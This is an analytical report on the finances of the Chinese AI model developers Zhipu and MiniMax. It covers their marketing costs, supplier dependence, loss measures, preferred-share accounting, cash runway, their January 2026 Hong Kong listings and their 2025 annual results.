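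MiniMax's marketing spending fell much further as a share of revenue, from 285 per cent in 2024 to 74 per cent in the first nine months of 2025, mostly because sales rose. The spending itself fell from $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2024 to $39.3 million in the same months of 2025. Had it stayed at $53.4 million, almost exactly MiniMax's revenue for the 2025 period, the ratio would still have dropped from 274 to 100 per cent between the two periods.

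MiniMax attributes the cut to an "organic user acquisition approach", meaning that people found its products without heavy advertising. To test this, it helps to compare 2025 with the last quarter of 2024, when the company was promoting its apps hardest. Subtracting the nine-month figures from the full-year ones gives that quarter's promotional spending and its count of new users:

| | Oct–Dec 2024 | Quarterly average, Jan–Sep 2025 | Change |
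|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional spending | $32.7 million | $12.1 million | −63% |
| New users, all apps | 38.8 million | 32.3 million | −17% |
| New users, Talkie/Xingye | 30.5 million | 17.0 million | −44% |
| New users, Hailuo AI | 5.7 million | 12.2 million | +114% |

The overall figures support MiniMax. Promotional spending fell by almost two-thirds while the number of new users fell by only a sixth, so the promotional cost per new user dropped from about 84 cents to 37 cents. Most of this success came from Hailuo, which gained 36.6 million users in nine months. Even if MiniMax had spent its whole promotional budget on Hailuo, each of those users would have cost about a dollar.

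Talkie's new users fell by nearly half after MiniMax sharply cut its advertising, which suggests that the company had been paying for many of them. Existing users mostly stayed, even without heavy promotion. The published averages imply about 21.6 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2024, compared with 20.1 million in 2025. Talkie was no longer growing, which fits the levelling-off in its revenue.

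MiniMax cut its marketing spending from about $7 million a month in 2024 to between $4 million and $5 million a month in 2025, roughly the same as Zhipu. MiniMax was mainly trying to attract app users, while Zhipu was mainly seeking institutional customers. Even after the cut, MiniMax spent $36.2 million on promotion in the first nine months of 2025, more than the $26.8 million its app users paid for subscriptions and credits.

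### Dependence on computing suppliers

Each company made more than half of its purchases from five suppliers. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu's five largest suppliers provided 50.2 per cent of its purchases, and the largest provided 13.4 per cent, down from 33.1 per cent in 2022. MiniMax relied more heavily on its main suppliers, with 62.5 per cent of its purchases in the first nine months of 2025 coming from the five largest and 23.9 per cent, or $54.9 million, from the largest. These shares cover all purchases, so each company's spending on computing alone may have been more concentrated.

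MiniMax's largest supplier was probably Alibaba, which develops competing models. Tiger Brokers' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* puts MiniMax's purchases from Alibaba Cloud at $58.4 million in those nine months, up from $40,000 in 2022. That is about 6 per cent more than MiniMax's figure for its largest supplier. China usually charges 6 per cent value-added tax on such services, so perhaps only one of the figures includes it.

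Alibaba also owned 13.7 per cent of MiniMax, according to Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*, and one of its executives sat on MiniMax's board. Some of the money investors put into MiniMax therefore went back to Alibaba as cloud revenue. The shareholding gave Alibaba a reason to keep supplying MiniMax, but MiniMax still depended on a competitor for cloud services, its largest single cost.

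Suppliers also gave MiniMax more time to pay. It owed them $70.2 million in September 2025, mainly for cloud services, up from $51.2 million nine months earlier. MiniMax calculates that its average payment time rose from 74 days in 2024 to 92 days, which it attributes to "improved supply chain management". The increase in what it owed had the same effect as $19 million of extra short-term credit. MiniMax had more than $1 billion in available funds, so it could easily have paid sooner.

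### Zhipu and the US Entity List

The United States added Zhipu to its Entity List on 16 January 2025, which further restricted the company's supplies. Depending on the company's entry, the licence requirement can cover exports from the United States, re-exports from other countries and transfers within a country, according to the *Entity List FAQs* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which keeps the list. A Chinese distributor may therefore also need a licence to supply Zhipu.

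Zhipu told investors that Washington's listing of the company had done no material harm and would do none in the near future. This assumed that Washington wouldn't widen the restrictions or list more companies, which is a lot to assume when Zhipu relies on other firms for most of its computing.

The accounts partly support Zhipu's position. The company spent 19 per cent more on research in the first half of 2025 than in the previous six months, and nearly all of that half came after the US added it to the Entity List, so it could evidently still buy computing power. But spending would probably also have risen if Zhipu had to pay more for the same amount of computing or make do with slower chips, and the figures don't rule out either.

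Zhipu, formally Knowledge Atlas, said in its 2025 results announcement that its models ran on Chinese chips about as efficiently as on leading foreign ones. That claim concerns inference, but about 97 per cent of Zhipu's spending on computing services in the first half of 2025 was for research. Training a large model on Chinese chips is generally harder than running one. In 2026, both companies raised their API prices because demand was strong and computing capacity remained limited, according to Caixin Global.

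### MiniMax's income from its investments

MiniMax had a second source of income that had nothing to do with AI. It had raised far more from investors than it had yet spent, and it put much of the money into bank deposits and wealth management products, which are investments sold by banks and other financial firms. The returns make up most of what it calls "other income and gains", shown here in millions of dollars:

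| | 2024 | Jan–Sep 2024 | Jan–Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 20.4 | 17.2 | 7.9 |
| Gains in the value of investments | 15.7 | 6.7 | 20.4 |
| Currency gains | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Other | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| **Total** | **36.2** | **25.3** | **31.2** |
| **As a share of revenue** | **118%** | **130%** | **58%** |

In 2024, MiniMax earned more from other income than from its customers. In the first nine months of 2025, this income was still two and a half times its gross profit. It narrowed the gap between MiniMax's costs and its revenue by about 14 per cent, from $229.2 million to $198.0 million.

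MiniMax earned roughly 3.8 per cent a year in interest and investment gains on the average of its cash and financial investments at the start and end of the period, which doesn't seem unusually lucky. It says its 2024 gains were mainly increases in the value of investments it had not yet sold. This income will shrink as MiniMax spends its investors' money, unless it raises more.

Zhipu earned much less this way. Its other income and investment gains came to 14 million yuan in the first half of 2025, or about 8 per cent of revenue. Zhipu reports its investment gains below its operating loss, whereas MiniMax lists its own directly under gross profit. A fair comparison of the two companies' operating losses has to leave this income out for both.

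## The losses at the time of the prospectuses, measured four ways

Zhipu and MiniMax each spent several times their revenue on research, so both reported heavy losses. In their latest accounts before listing, Zhipu's net loss was 12.4 times its revenue (first half of 2025) and MiniMax's was 9.6 times (first nine months of 2025). MiniMax used up only about $4 of cash for each dollar of revenue. The widely repeated summary that both companies lost more than $10 for every $1 they earned is therefore wrong for MiniMax. China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026), a newsletter article from the month of the listings, says below its headline that the companies "lose" more than $10. The headline itself says they "burn" $10, which is also wrong for MiniMax.

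### The four measures and the $10 claim

Both companies published four figures that a reader might take for "the loss":

- Net loss is what remains after every cost and charge under international accounting standards (IFRS), including charges that involve no payment of cash.
- Adjusted net loss leaves out three of those charges: pay in the form of shares, charges on the shares held by early investors, and the cost of listing.
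- Operating cash outflow is the cash that the day-to-day business used up, after counting what customers paid.
- Cash burn is each company's own measure, which adds spending on equipment and leases to the operating outflow. Zhipu also includes money it puts into certain investments.

The table divides each measure by revenue in the same period, so 9.5 means a loss of 9.5 yuan for every yuan of revenue, or $9.50 for every dollar:

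| | Zhipu 2024 | Zhipu Jan–Jun 2025 | MiniMax 2024 | MiniMax Jan–Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net loss | 9.5 | 12.4 | 15.2 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted net loss | 7.9 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Operating cash outflow | 7.2 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| Cash burn (own definitions) | 7.5 | 10.3 | 8.5 | 4.0 |

For example, Zhipu's net loss in the first half of 2025 was 2,357.9 million yuan on revenue of 190.9 million:

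$$\frac{2{,}357.9}{190.9} \approx 12.4$$

Zhipu gives its cash burn as a monthly average, so the last row multiplies that average by the number of months before dividing.

The $10 claim fits the net losses of Zhipu in the first half of 2025 and MiniMax in 2024. None of the four measures is above 10 for both companies in 2024, or for both in their latest periods. The article's text is more accurate than its summary, because it puts Zhipu's ratio above 12 to 1 and MiniMax's at "approaching 10:1".

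MiniMax fell about 40 cents short of the headline's $10 mark, which is a minor discrepancy. The word "burn" is more misleading. MiniMax's cash burn over nine months was $211.3 million, not the more than $530 million that the headline implies if taken literally. Zhipu's own figure for cash burn, 10.3 times revenue, does match the headline, but it counts money that Zhipu moves into investments and still owns. Its day-to-day business used up 7.0 yuan for each yuan of revenue.

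Zhipu's seasonal sales also make its half-year ratios look worse than full-year ratios would. In the first half of 2024, its net loss was 27.5 times revenue and its operating cash outflow was 22.1 times revenue. A year later, both ratios had fallen by more than half. Over the whole of 2025, its adjusted loss was about 4.4 times revenue, according to Dolphin Research, which analyses listed companies for investors.

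MiniMax's ratios fell quickly too. In the first nine months of 2024, its net loss was 15.6 times revenue and its operating cash outflow was 10.1 times revenue. The headline would therefore have been about right for MiniMax a year earlier.

Both companies' adjusted losses grew even as the ratios fell. Between the two nine-month periods, MiniMax's revenue rose by $34.0 million and its adjusted loss by $16.1 million. Between the two half-years, Zhipu's revenue rose by 146 million yuan and its adjusted loss by 722 million, or nearly five yuan for each extra yuan of revenue.

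### Charges on investors' shares

The largest charge in MiniMax's net loss was non-cash and came from how companies account for shares they sell to investors before listing.

Such investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry more rights than ordinary ones. These often include a right to make the company buy the shares back in certain circumstances, for instance if it fails to list by an agreed date. Because the company may have to return the money, accounting standards generally treat such shares as a liability, much like a debt.

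Suppose investors pay $100 million for preferred shares in a start-up, and the company records a liability of that amount. A year later the business looks more promising and the shares are worth $200 million. If the company records them at market value, it raises the liability to $200 million and books the $100 million increase as a loss, but its cash balance doesn't change. If the shares had instead fallen to $50 million, it would have booked a gain of $50 million.

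MiniMax uses this method. At the start of 2025 it recorded its preferred shares as a liability of $1,581.9 million. Over the next nine months it sold another $426.3 million of them, and revaluing the shares added $313.0 million, which took the liability to $2,321.2 million. Including a small charge on some bonds, the revaluation loss was $313.5 million, or 61 per cent of the $512.0 million net loss. MiniMax attributes it to "continued increases in our valuation", which raise the liability and therefore the reported loss.

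This effect grew stronger just before the listing. By the end of November 2025 the liability had reached $3,091.7 million, up $770 million in two months, and MiniMax says the main cause was again the rising value of the shares. That increase was larger than the company's net loss for the previous nine months and about 14 times its revenue for that period.

Zhipu's investors also had the right to sell their shares back to the company, but Zhipu measured the obligation differently, as the present value of what it might have to pay. Suppose a company has promised to buy back shares for $121 million in two years. At 10 per cent interest, that promise is worth $100 million today and $110 million in a year's time. The company books a charge of $10 million in the first year and $11 million in the second, like interest on a loan. The charge depends on the size of the promised payment and how soon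 it is due, so a jump in the market value of the shares doesn't change it.

Zhipu's charge was 429.3 million yuan in the first half of 2025, or 18 per cent of its net loss of 2,357.9 million. The charge more than doubled from 201.2 million a year earlier, presumably because Zhipu had raised more money on these terms.

The two accounting methods account for nearly all of the gap between the companies' 2024 net losses relative to revenue. MiniMax lost 15.2 times its revenue that year and Zhipu lost 9.5 times. Charges on investors' shares were 7.0 times revenue at MiniMax and 1.5 times at Zhipu. Adjusted net loss, which excludes those charges, was almost the same for both, at 8.0 times revenue for MiniMax and 7.9 times for Zhipu.

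### Net liabilities before listing

The same shares are why both companies appeared to owe more than they owned. MiniMax reported net liabilities of $1,303.5 million at the end of September 2025, and Zhipu reported 6,150.8 million yuan at the end of June. Figures like these would suggest that most companies were close to insolvency.

Without its preferred shares, MiniMax would have had net assets of about $1,018 million, most of it cash and financial investments. Zhipu's obligations to investors had grown by 9.1 billion yuan since the end of 2022. Without that increase, it would have had net assets of roughly 3 billion yuan.

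Listing removed both the liabilities and the charges. MiniMax's preferred shares converted automatically into ordinary shares, and Zhipu's investors gave up their special rights. Holders of ordinary shares can sell them but can't ask the company for their money back, so the company no longer has a repayment obligation to record and revalue. The amounts moved from liabilities to equity, the shareholders' part of the balance sheet.

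In June 2025, Zhipu had total assets of 5.1 billion yuan, a little over half of what it recorded as owing to its investors. If the listing had failed and enough investors had been entitled to their money back, Zhipu couldn't have repaid them.

### The case for and against adjusted figures

The adjustments from net loss to adjusted net loss were as follows in the latest periods:

| | Zhipu Jan–Jun 2025 (million yuan) | MiniMax Jan–Sep 2025 (US$ million) |
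|---|---|---|
| Net loss | 2,357.9 | 512.0 |
| Less charges on investors' shares | 429.3 | 313.5 |
| Less share-based pay | 158.9 | 8.6 |
| Less listing costs | 17.7 | 3.7 |
| **Adjusted net loss** | **1,752.0** | **186.3** |

The listing costs, which both companies blacked out in their post-hearing packs, follow by subtraction from the other lines.

There are strong reasons to leave out the charges on investors' shares. They used no cash, they ended when the companies listed, and the two companies calculated them differently. They also make changes in the business itself harder to see. MiniMax's adjusted loss rose by 9 per cent between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, but its net loss rose by 68 per cent, which could give the impression that the company was losing control of its costs.

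Listing costs are small here and unlikely to recur on the same scale, so it makes little difference whether one counts them.

Leaving out share-based pay is harder to justify. Both companies point out that it uses no cash, and Zhipu adds that it doesn't expect to make cash payments for it later. But other shareholders bear the cost. If a company with 100 shares gives five new ones to its staff, each existing shareholder's stake shrinks by about 5 per cent. Staff also accept these awards in place of some salary, so a company that stopped making them would probably have to pay more in cash.

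This objection matters much more for Zhipu, whose share-based pay in the first half of 2025 equalled 83 per cent of its revenue. Counting share-based pay as a cost raises the adjusted loss from 9.2 to 10.0 times revenue at Zhipu, but only from 3.5 to 3.6 times at MiniMax.

The reported expense may also be too low. An outside valuer prices MiniMax's staff options on the day they are granted, and MiniMax spreads that cost over the period in which staff earn them. It doesn't raise the cost if the company later becomes more valuable. So when its valuation climbed in 2025, MiniMax recorded a large loss on the investors' shares but no matching increase in the cost of options it had already granted, although those options had presumably become more valuable too.

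The adjusted figures also include income from investments. Without its other income and gains, MiniMax's adjusted loss in the nine months would have been $217.5 million, or 4.1 times revenue. Leaving out such income hardly changes Zhipu's ratio of adjusted loss to revenue.

Companies choose their own adjustments, and both Zhipu and MiniMax warn that their figures may not be comparable with those of other companies. But the two exclude the same three items, which makes comparing them safer than usual. The fairest measure for this comparison is probably the adjusted loss with share-based pay counted as an expense. On that basis, Zhipu lost 8.0 times its revenue in 2024 and MiniMax lost 8.2 times. In their latest periods, the figures were 10.0 for Zhipu and 3.6 for MiniMax, though Zhipu's seasonal sales account for part of that gap.

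### Why cash and losses differ

Operating cash outflow can be measured without deciding which charges to exclude, but it depends on when a company pays its bills and when its customers pay theirs. In the first half of 2025 Zhipu's operating outflow was 1,327.2 million yuan, about 425 million less than its adjusted loss. More than half of the difference arose because the amount Zhipu owed to suppliers and others rose by 238.3 million yuan. If it had paid that sum before the end of June, its operating outflow would have been 8.2 times revenue instead of 7.0.

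Much of the remaining difference is probably depreciation on Zhipu's own equipment, which adds to the loss but takes no further cash.

At MiniMax, by contrast, the operating cash outflow in the first nine months of 2025 was larger than the adjusted loss, at $209.4 million against $186.3 million. Gains on investments of $20.4 million reduced the adjusted loss but brought in no operating cash.

In 2025 MiniMax was evidently also paying many advertising bills from late 2024, when it had promoted its apps heavily. It spent $53.5 million of cash on marketing and promotion in those nine months, excluding staff pay, but recorded only about $36.4 million of such costs. Its miscellaneous unpaid bills fell from $25.6 million to $7.1 million over the same period, which MiniMax attributes mainly to lower spending on promotion.

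These payments raised MiniMax's cash outflow above its current spending, but slower payment of its cloud suppliers lowered it by roughly the same amount. MiniMax's figure of 3.9 times revenue is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the business was using up, while Zhipu's 7.0 somewhat understates it.

### Two definitions of cash burn

Operating cash outflow leaves out money spent on computers, office equipment and some leases, which a company also needs to keep going. Cash burn is meant to include them. The two companies built their figures from these parts:

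| Included in cash burn | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Net cash used in operations | Yes | Yes |
| Purchases of equipment | Yes | Yes |
| Lease payments | Yes | Yes |
| Net purchases of wealth management products | Yes | No |

MiniMax owned almost no equipment, and spending on equipment and leases added only about $2 million to its operating outflow in the first nine months of 2025.

The last line of the table matters a great deal for Zhipu because its definition of cash burn includes purchases and sales of wealth management products. Buying a product for 100 million yuan adds that amount to cash burn, even though the company has less cash but is no poorer. Selling the product later subtracts the same amount.

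Buying and selling investments can raise or lower reported cash burn. In 2022 Zhipu's operations used 68.2 million yuan, or 5.7 million a month, but it reported cash burn of 3.0 million a month. The reported figure was lower only because Zhipu sold more investments than it bought that year.

Applying a similar definition to MiniMax would count its financial investments as cash burn. MiniMax put about $498 million more into these investments than it took out in 2024, because it had just raised a large sum and did not need all of it immediately. Adding that amount to its cash burn would raise the 2024 ratio from 8.5 to about 25 times revenue. For the first nine months of 2025, the ratio would rise from 4.0 to 6.8. The comparison is rough, since Zhipu might not class all of these investments as wealth management products, but it shows that the measure can differ greatly from the cash a business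 actually consumes.

Zhipu's cash burn in the first half of 2025 averaged 327.3 million yuan a month, or about US$45 million. Operations used 221.2 million yuan of this, or about $31 million, and the other 106 million went on equipment, leases and wealth management products. Zhipu's long-term assets, which include its computers, hardly grew in that period, so a good part of the 106 million probably went into wealth management products. On MiniMax's definition, Zhipu's cash burn would have been between $31 million and $45 million a month. MiniMax averaged $23.5 million a month in the first nine months of 2025, so Zhipu was using up cash faster on either definition, but perhaps by only a third.

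The monthly figure MiniMax gave investors was higher, at $27.9 million. This was its forecast average for the whole of 2025, whereas Zhipu's 327.3 million yuan was an average of six months that had already ended. The two companies also defined their figures differently.

MiniMax's forecast also implies a sharp rise in spending at the end of the year. An average of $27.9 million a month comes to $334.8 million over twelve months, and MiniMax had used $211.3 million by September:

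$$\frac{12 \times 27.9 - 211.3}{3} \approx 41.2$$

MiniMax would have had to use about $41 million a month from October to December, 75 per cent more than its average until then. The company says it expected greater efficiency and lower marketing costs to partly offset an increase in research spending.

MiniMax's balance sheet shows little sign of such a jump in October and November. Its cash, deposits and short-term investments fell from $1,032 million at the end of September to $986 million at the end of November, or about $23 million a month. To reach the forecast, it would have had to use roughly $78 million in December. The November figures are unaudited and may understate spending, because up to $70 million of long-term investments could have moved into the short-term category as they neared maturity. Large cloud bills could also have fallen due in December. But MiniMax describes the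 $27.9 million as about 1.3 times its monthly average for 2024, which sounds more like a cautious round multiple than a detailed budget. Caution would make sense, since MiniMax used the same figure to tell investors how long its money would last.

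## January to March 2026: the listings and the first annual accounts

Zhipu raised about US$640 million from its listing and MiniMax about US$620 million, at nearly the same valuation. Each told investors that it could operate for more than three years with that money, but Zhipu also counted other funds, most of which were credit it had not yet borrowed. Their first annual accounts after listing showed that both companies more than doubled their revenue in 2025. Each company's gross profit that year was less than a seventh of its 2024 research spending.

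### Price and demand

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 8 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 |
| Price per share | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| Shares sold | 43.0 million | 29.2 million |
| Money raised, before costs | HK$5.00 billion | HK$4.82 billion |
| Value of the company at that price | HK$51.2 billion | about HK$51.0 billion |
| Value as a multiple of 2025 revenue | about 64 | about 83 |

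Zhipu set a single price and at first sold 37.4 million shares for HK$4.35 billion. That price valued the company at HK$51.16 billion, according to Qi in *China’s Zhipu AI launches US$560 million share sale*. Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) gave HK$51.8 billion, which fits a share count that includes another 5.6 million shares the banks running the sale had an option to take. The banks took up that option on 4 February, which brought Zhipu a further HK$632.6 million after costs.

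MiniMax offered its shares at HK$151 to HK$165 and chose the top of the range. It planned to stop taking orders from institutions a day early because of strong demand, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *MiniMax Plans to Price IPO at the Top* (2026). DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax Group raises $619m in Hong Kong IPO* reported that the company sold 29.2 million shares, up from the 25.4 million it had first offered. etnet, a Hong Kong financial data service, valued the company at HK$50.4 billion at the top price, and the extra shares add about HK$0.6 billion.

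KrASIA's *MiniMax IPO oversubscribed 1,209 times* measures demand by comparing HK$253.3 billion of margin orders, which investors place with money borrowed from brokers, with the shares set aside for the Hong Kong public. Those shares were only 5 per cent of the original offer and worth about HK$209 million. Investors also tend to order far more of a popular offer than they want, because they expect to receive only a fraction of it.

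The commitments of cornerstone investors, who agree before a sale opens to buy a fixed amount, are more informative. Fourteen of them, including Alibaba and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, promised MiniMax HK$2.72 billion, or 56 per cent of what it raised. Eleven took nearly 70 per cent of the shares Zhipu offered, according to an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's article. Both companies therefore had buyers for more than half of the shares they were offering before the public could order any.

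### The first weeks of trading

MiniMax's shares closed their first day at HK$345, up 109 per cent from the offer price of HK$165, which valued the company at US$13.5 billion, according to Caproasia's *China AI Startup MiniMax Hong Kong IPO Share Price Increased +109%* (2026). The 29 million shares it had sold for HK$4.82 billion were then worth about HK$10.1 billion. The difference of roughly US$675 million went to the buyers and would have paid for about two years of MiniMax's forecast cash burn. MiniMax could probably have charged more than HK$165, though hardly as much as HK$345 for that many shares.

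Zhipu's shares started more quietly. In the first weeks after a listing, a bank acting for the underwriters may buy shares to support the price. Zhipu, listed as Knowledge Atlas, later reported that its bank made all its purchases on the first day, buying 722,600 shares at between HK$116.10 and HK$116.20. The shares must therefore have traded at or just below the offer price for part of that day. The bank later sold the same number at between HK$190.70 and HK$262. Its last sale, on 2 February, was at HK$246.40, more than twice the offer price.

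### Planned use of the proceeds

Zhipu expected to raise HK$4.17 billion after costs from the original offer. It allocated 70 per cent to research on general-purpose models and 10 per cent each to its platform for model access, to partnerships and investments, and to working capital. It planned to spend the additional HK$632.6 million in the same proportions.

Like Zhipu, MiniMax planned to spend 70 per cent of its IPO proceeds on model research. Another 20 per cent was for developing its products and expanding them worldwide, and 10 per cent was for working capital. The figure of 90 per cent for research and development combines the first two shares, although "global scaling" of an app is not research in the usual sense.

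The sums are small compared with what the companies were already spending. Including the additional shares, Zhipu's research allocation comes to about 3.05 billion yuan, slightly less than the 3.18 billion it spent on research in 2025. Zhipu meant to spend this money over 2026 to 2028, according to Caixin Global's summary. MiniMax's allocation, about US$343 million at the middle of its price range, would cover 16 months of research at the 2025 rate. Maples Group, a law firm that advised MiniMax on the listing, says the company planned to use its proceeds over five years. Both plans therefore relied on other money from customers, existing funds or later investors.

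### How long the money would last

The final prospectuses included the runway estimates that both companies had blacked out in their drafts. Each company divided the funds it could draw on by an assumed monthly cash burn:

$$\text{Zhipu: } \frac{8{,}943.1 \text{ million yuan}}{327.3 \text{ million yuan a month}} \approx 27.3 \text{ months}$$

$$\text{MiniMax: } \frac{\$1{,}046.2 \text{ million}}{\$28.1 \text{ million a month}} \approx 37.2 \text{ months}$$

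Zhipu counted its funds at the end of October 2025 and MiniMax at the end of September. MiniMax's draft had given a slightly lower burn of $27.9 million a month, which also works out at about 37 months. The next table adds the listing money:

| Runway in months | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Without the listing money | 27 | 37 |
| With the proceeds the company expected | 39 | 54 |
| With the amount it actually raised | about 41 | about 58 |

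The figures in the last row are higher than the companies' own estimates because Zhipu had left out the additional shares, and MiniMax had assumed the lowest price in its range and no increase in the size of the offer. MiniMax's proceeds after costs come to roughly $590 million if costs took about the same share as in its own estimate.

Besides the cash burn itself, Zhipu's estimate assumed that the company would not hire many more people, especially in research, and had no plans for large capital investments or large equipment purchases.

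The assumption about hiring soon looked doubtful. According to Caixin Global's summary, Zhipu had a workforce of around 800 in mid-2025. By the end of the year, the company had 1,094 permanent employees. The effect on the runway would be limited, because pay excluding share awards averaged about 67 million yuan a month in 2025, a fifth of the assumed burn.

The assumptions about equipment fit the 2025 accounts better. Zhipu's capital expenditure fell from 462 million yuan in 2024 to 75 million in 2025, but the company explains that it had switched from leasing computing equipment to buying computing as a service, so the cost moved to another line. The estimate had no explicit allowance for training larger models, which could raise cash burn much faster than hiring.

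Bank credit makes a bigger difference to the comparison. MiniMax's $1,046 million included only $39 million of unused credit. At the end of December, Zhipu had 5.24 billion yuan of unused credit but only 2.64 billion in cash and short-term investments. Any credit a company draws has to be repaid with interest, and a company that is still losing money would probably need another share sale to repay it. Without the credit, Zhipu's year-end funds would have lasted eight months at the assumed burn, or about 21 months with everything it raised from the listing.

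Zhipu was too cautious in one respect, because its measure of cash burn includes purchases of wealth management products. Its operations used 221 million yuan a month in the first half of 2025, and at that rate the October funds would have lasted 40 months.

The year-end balance sheets allow a first check of both forecasts. Zhipu's cash, short-term investments and unused credit fell by about 1.07 billion yuan in November and December, or about 535 million a month, much faster than 327 million a month. Some of the fall may come from a credit line that expired or that Zhipu counted differently in the two documents, so two months of data are not enough to show that its cash burn had risen. Zhipu was also leaving more bills unpaid. It owed 727 million yuan for computing services at the end of 2025, up from 269 million a year earlier and slightly more than its revenue for the year.

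MiniMax, by contrast, spent less than it had forecast. Its cash, deposits and financial investments fell from $1,102 million at the end of September to $1,050 million at the end of December. That was about $17 million a month, compared with the $41 million or so implied by its forecast for the year. Without investment gains, the fall would have been about $20 million a month. MiniMax therefore seems to have forecast cautiously, as the November balance had already suggested. Some of the money was not immediately available, since the long-term investments mature after 18 to 36 months, according to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025*.

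A runway estimate is also a poor guide to when a company will next raise money. Less than half a year after listing, Zhipu was planning to raise another 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, according to The Bamboo Works' *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return*.

### The accounts for 2025

The full-year figures come from Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* and MiniMax's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*. The lower four rows are multiples of revenue:

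| | Zhipu 2024 | Zhipu 2025 | MiniMax 2024 | MiniMax 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 312 million yuan | 724 million yuan | $30.5 million | $79.0 million |
| Gross margin | 56.3% | 41.0% | 12.2% | 25.4% |
| Research and development | 7.0 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Net loss | 9.5 | 6.5 | 15.2 | 23.7 |
| Adjusted net loss | 7.9 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Adjusted net loss, counting share-based pay | 8.0 | 5.2 | 8.2 | 3.5 |

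MiniMax's net loss quadrupled to $1,872 million, or about $24 for each dollar of revenue, but $1,590 million of that came from the non-cash revaluation of its preferred shares. Growth in the revaluation charge accounts for 98 per cent of the increase in the net loss since 2024. The adjusted loss rose by less than 3 per cent, to $251 million, while revenue rose by 159 per cent, so the adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from $8.0 to $3.2.

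Most of the revaluation came in the last quarter of the year, as the listing approached. Subtracting the nine-month figures from the full-year ones gives a charge of $1,276 million for that quarter. In the same quarter, MiniMax's revenue was $25.6 million and its adjusted loss was $64.6 million, or 2.5 times revenue.

Apps still brought in 67 per cent of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, but the share from the Open Platform and enterprise services rose from 29 per cent in the first nine months to 41 per cent, or $10.5 million, in the fourth quarter. The gross margin for that quarter was about 30 per cent, as one would expect from growth in the more profitable business. MiniMax, however, attributes the year's improvement in margin to more efficient models and systems and better use of its infrastructure.

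Zhipu's net loss was 4.72 billion yuan and its adjusted loss was 3.18 billion. The adjusted loss grew by 716 million yuan over the year, all of it in the first half. The second-half adjusted loss was 1.43 billion yuan, almost the same as a year earlier, although revenue doubled to 533 million.

That comparison makes Zhipu's results look better because adjusted loss excludes share-based pay, which rose from about 19 million yuan in the second half of 2024 to 399 million in the second half of 2025. When that pay is included, the second-half loss rose by about a quarter. Share-based pay for the whole of 2025 was 558 million yuan, or 77 per cent of revenue.

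On-premise deployment brought in 534 million yuan, or 74 per cent of Zhipu's revenue. Cloud-based deployment, in which customers use models that Zhipu runs for them, brought in the other 190 million. Zhipu earned 161 million of that in the second half, more than five times as much as in the first.

The cloud business also became profitable before research and other overheads, as its gross margin rose from slightly negative in the first half of 2025 to about 22 per cent in the second. Knowledge Atlas Technology attributes the improvement over the year to more efficient inference, economies of scale and higher prices.

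Zhipu's overall gross margin fell by 15 percentage points, even though its cloud margin improved. The company attributes the fall to more cloud revenue and a lower margin from on-premise installations. The lower on-premise margin had the larger effect. If each business had kept its 2024 margin, the shift towards the cloud would have lowered the overall margin from 56.3 to about 49.5 per cent. The fall in the on-premise margin from 66.0 to 48.8 per cent lowered it by almost 13 more points, and the better cloud margin raised it by about four.

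Zhipu's new breakdown by product shows that the on-premise margin fell in sales of general-purpose models to enterprises, which made up half of all revenue. Their gross margin dropped from 69.6 per cent in 2024 to 47.0 per cent. The margin on agents, which carry out tasks in a customer's business, rose slightly to 52.3 per cent. Zhipu says it used more delivery resources to meet customers' needs and calls the decline temporary. It may be right, but a business that has to do more work for each installation is harder to expand than one that sells copies of the same software.

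The amount customers owed Zhipu, after an allowance for bills it might never collect, also rose from 91 million to 303 million yuan by the end of 2025, or 42 per cent of the year's revenue. Four-fifths of this was less than three months old, so the increase probably reflects the usual year-end rush of sales more than customers refusing to pay.

### Revenue against the previous year's research

Dolphin Research compares each year's revenue with the previous year's research spending, because research mostly goes into models that will bring in money later. Zhipu's 2025 revenue of 724 million yuan was 33 per cent of the 2,195 million yuan it spent on research in 2024.

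Gross profit is a fairer measure than revenue, because a company can't use the same yuan to pay for both research and the computing power and staff that serve its customers. On this basis, Zhipu recovered much less:

$$\frac{296.7}{2{,}195.4} \approx 14\%$$

The same calculations for both companies and for earlier years give:

| As a share of the previous year's research spending | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
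|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu: revenue | 148% | 59% | 33% |
| Zhipu: gross profit | 95% | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax: revenue | 33% | 44% | 42% |
| MiniMax: gross profit | −8% | 5% | 11% |

In 2025, MiniMax did better than Zhipu on the revenue test but worse on the stricter gross profit test, because it keeps less of each sale. MiniMax's result on the gross profit test was improving, however, while Zhipu's was getting worse. Zhipu almost passed that test in 2023, when its gross profit had to cover only 84 million yuan of research spending from the year before. Its gross profit has since grown nearly fourfold, but the research spending it must cover has grown 26-fold.

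A single year may be too short, because a model can keep earning after its first year and some research produces methods that a company reuses in later models. Adding up several years partly allows for this. Zhipu's gross profit from 2023 to 2025 came to 20 per cent of its research spending from 2022 to 2024, and MiniMax's came to 9 per cent. The longer period improves Zhipu's result slightly, but both companies remain far from recovering their research spending.

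The test is also lenient because gross profit has to cover marketing and administration as well as research. In 2025, Zhipu spent 896 million yuan on marketing and administration, three times its gross profit, and MiniMax spent $89 million, more than four times its gross profit. After those costs, neither company had any gross profit left to put towards the previous year's research.

Both companies increased their research spending in 2025. To cover that amount in 2026, Zhipu would need a gross profit of 3.18 billion yuan, almost 11 times its 2025 gross profit. MiniMax would need $253 million, nearly 13 times its 2025 gross profit.

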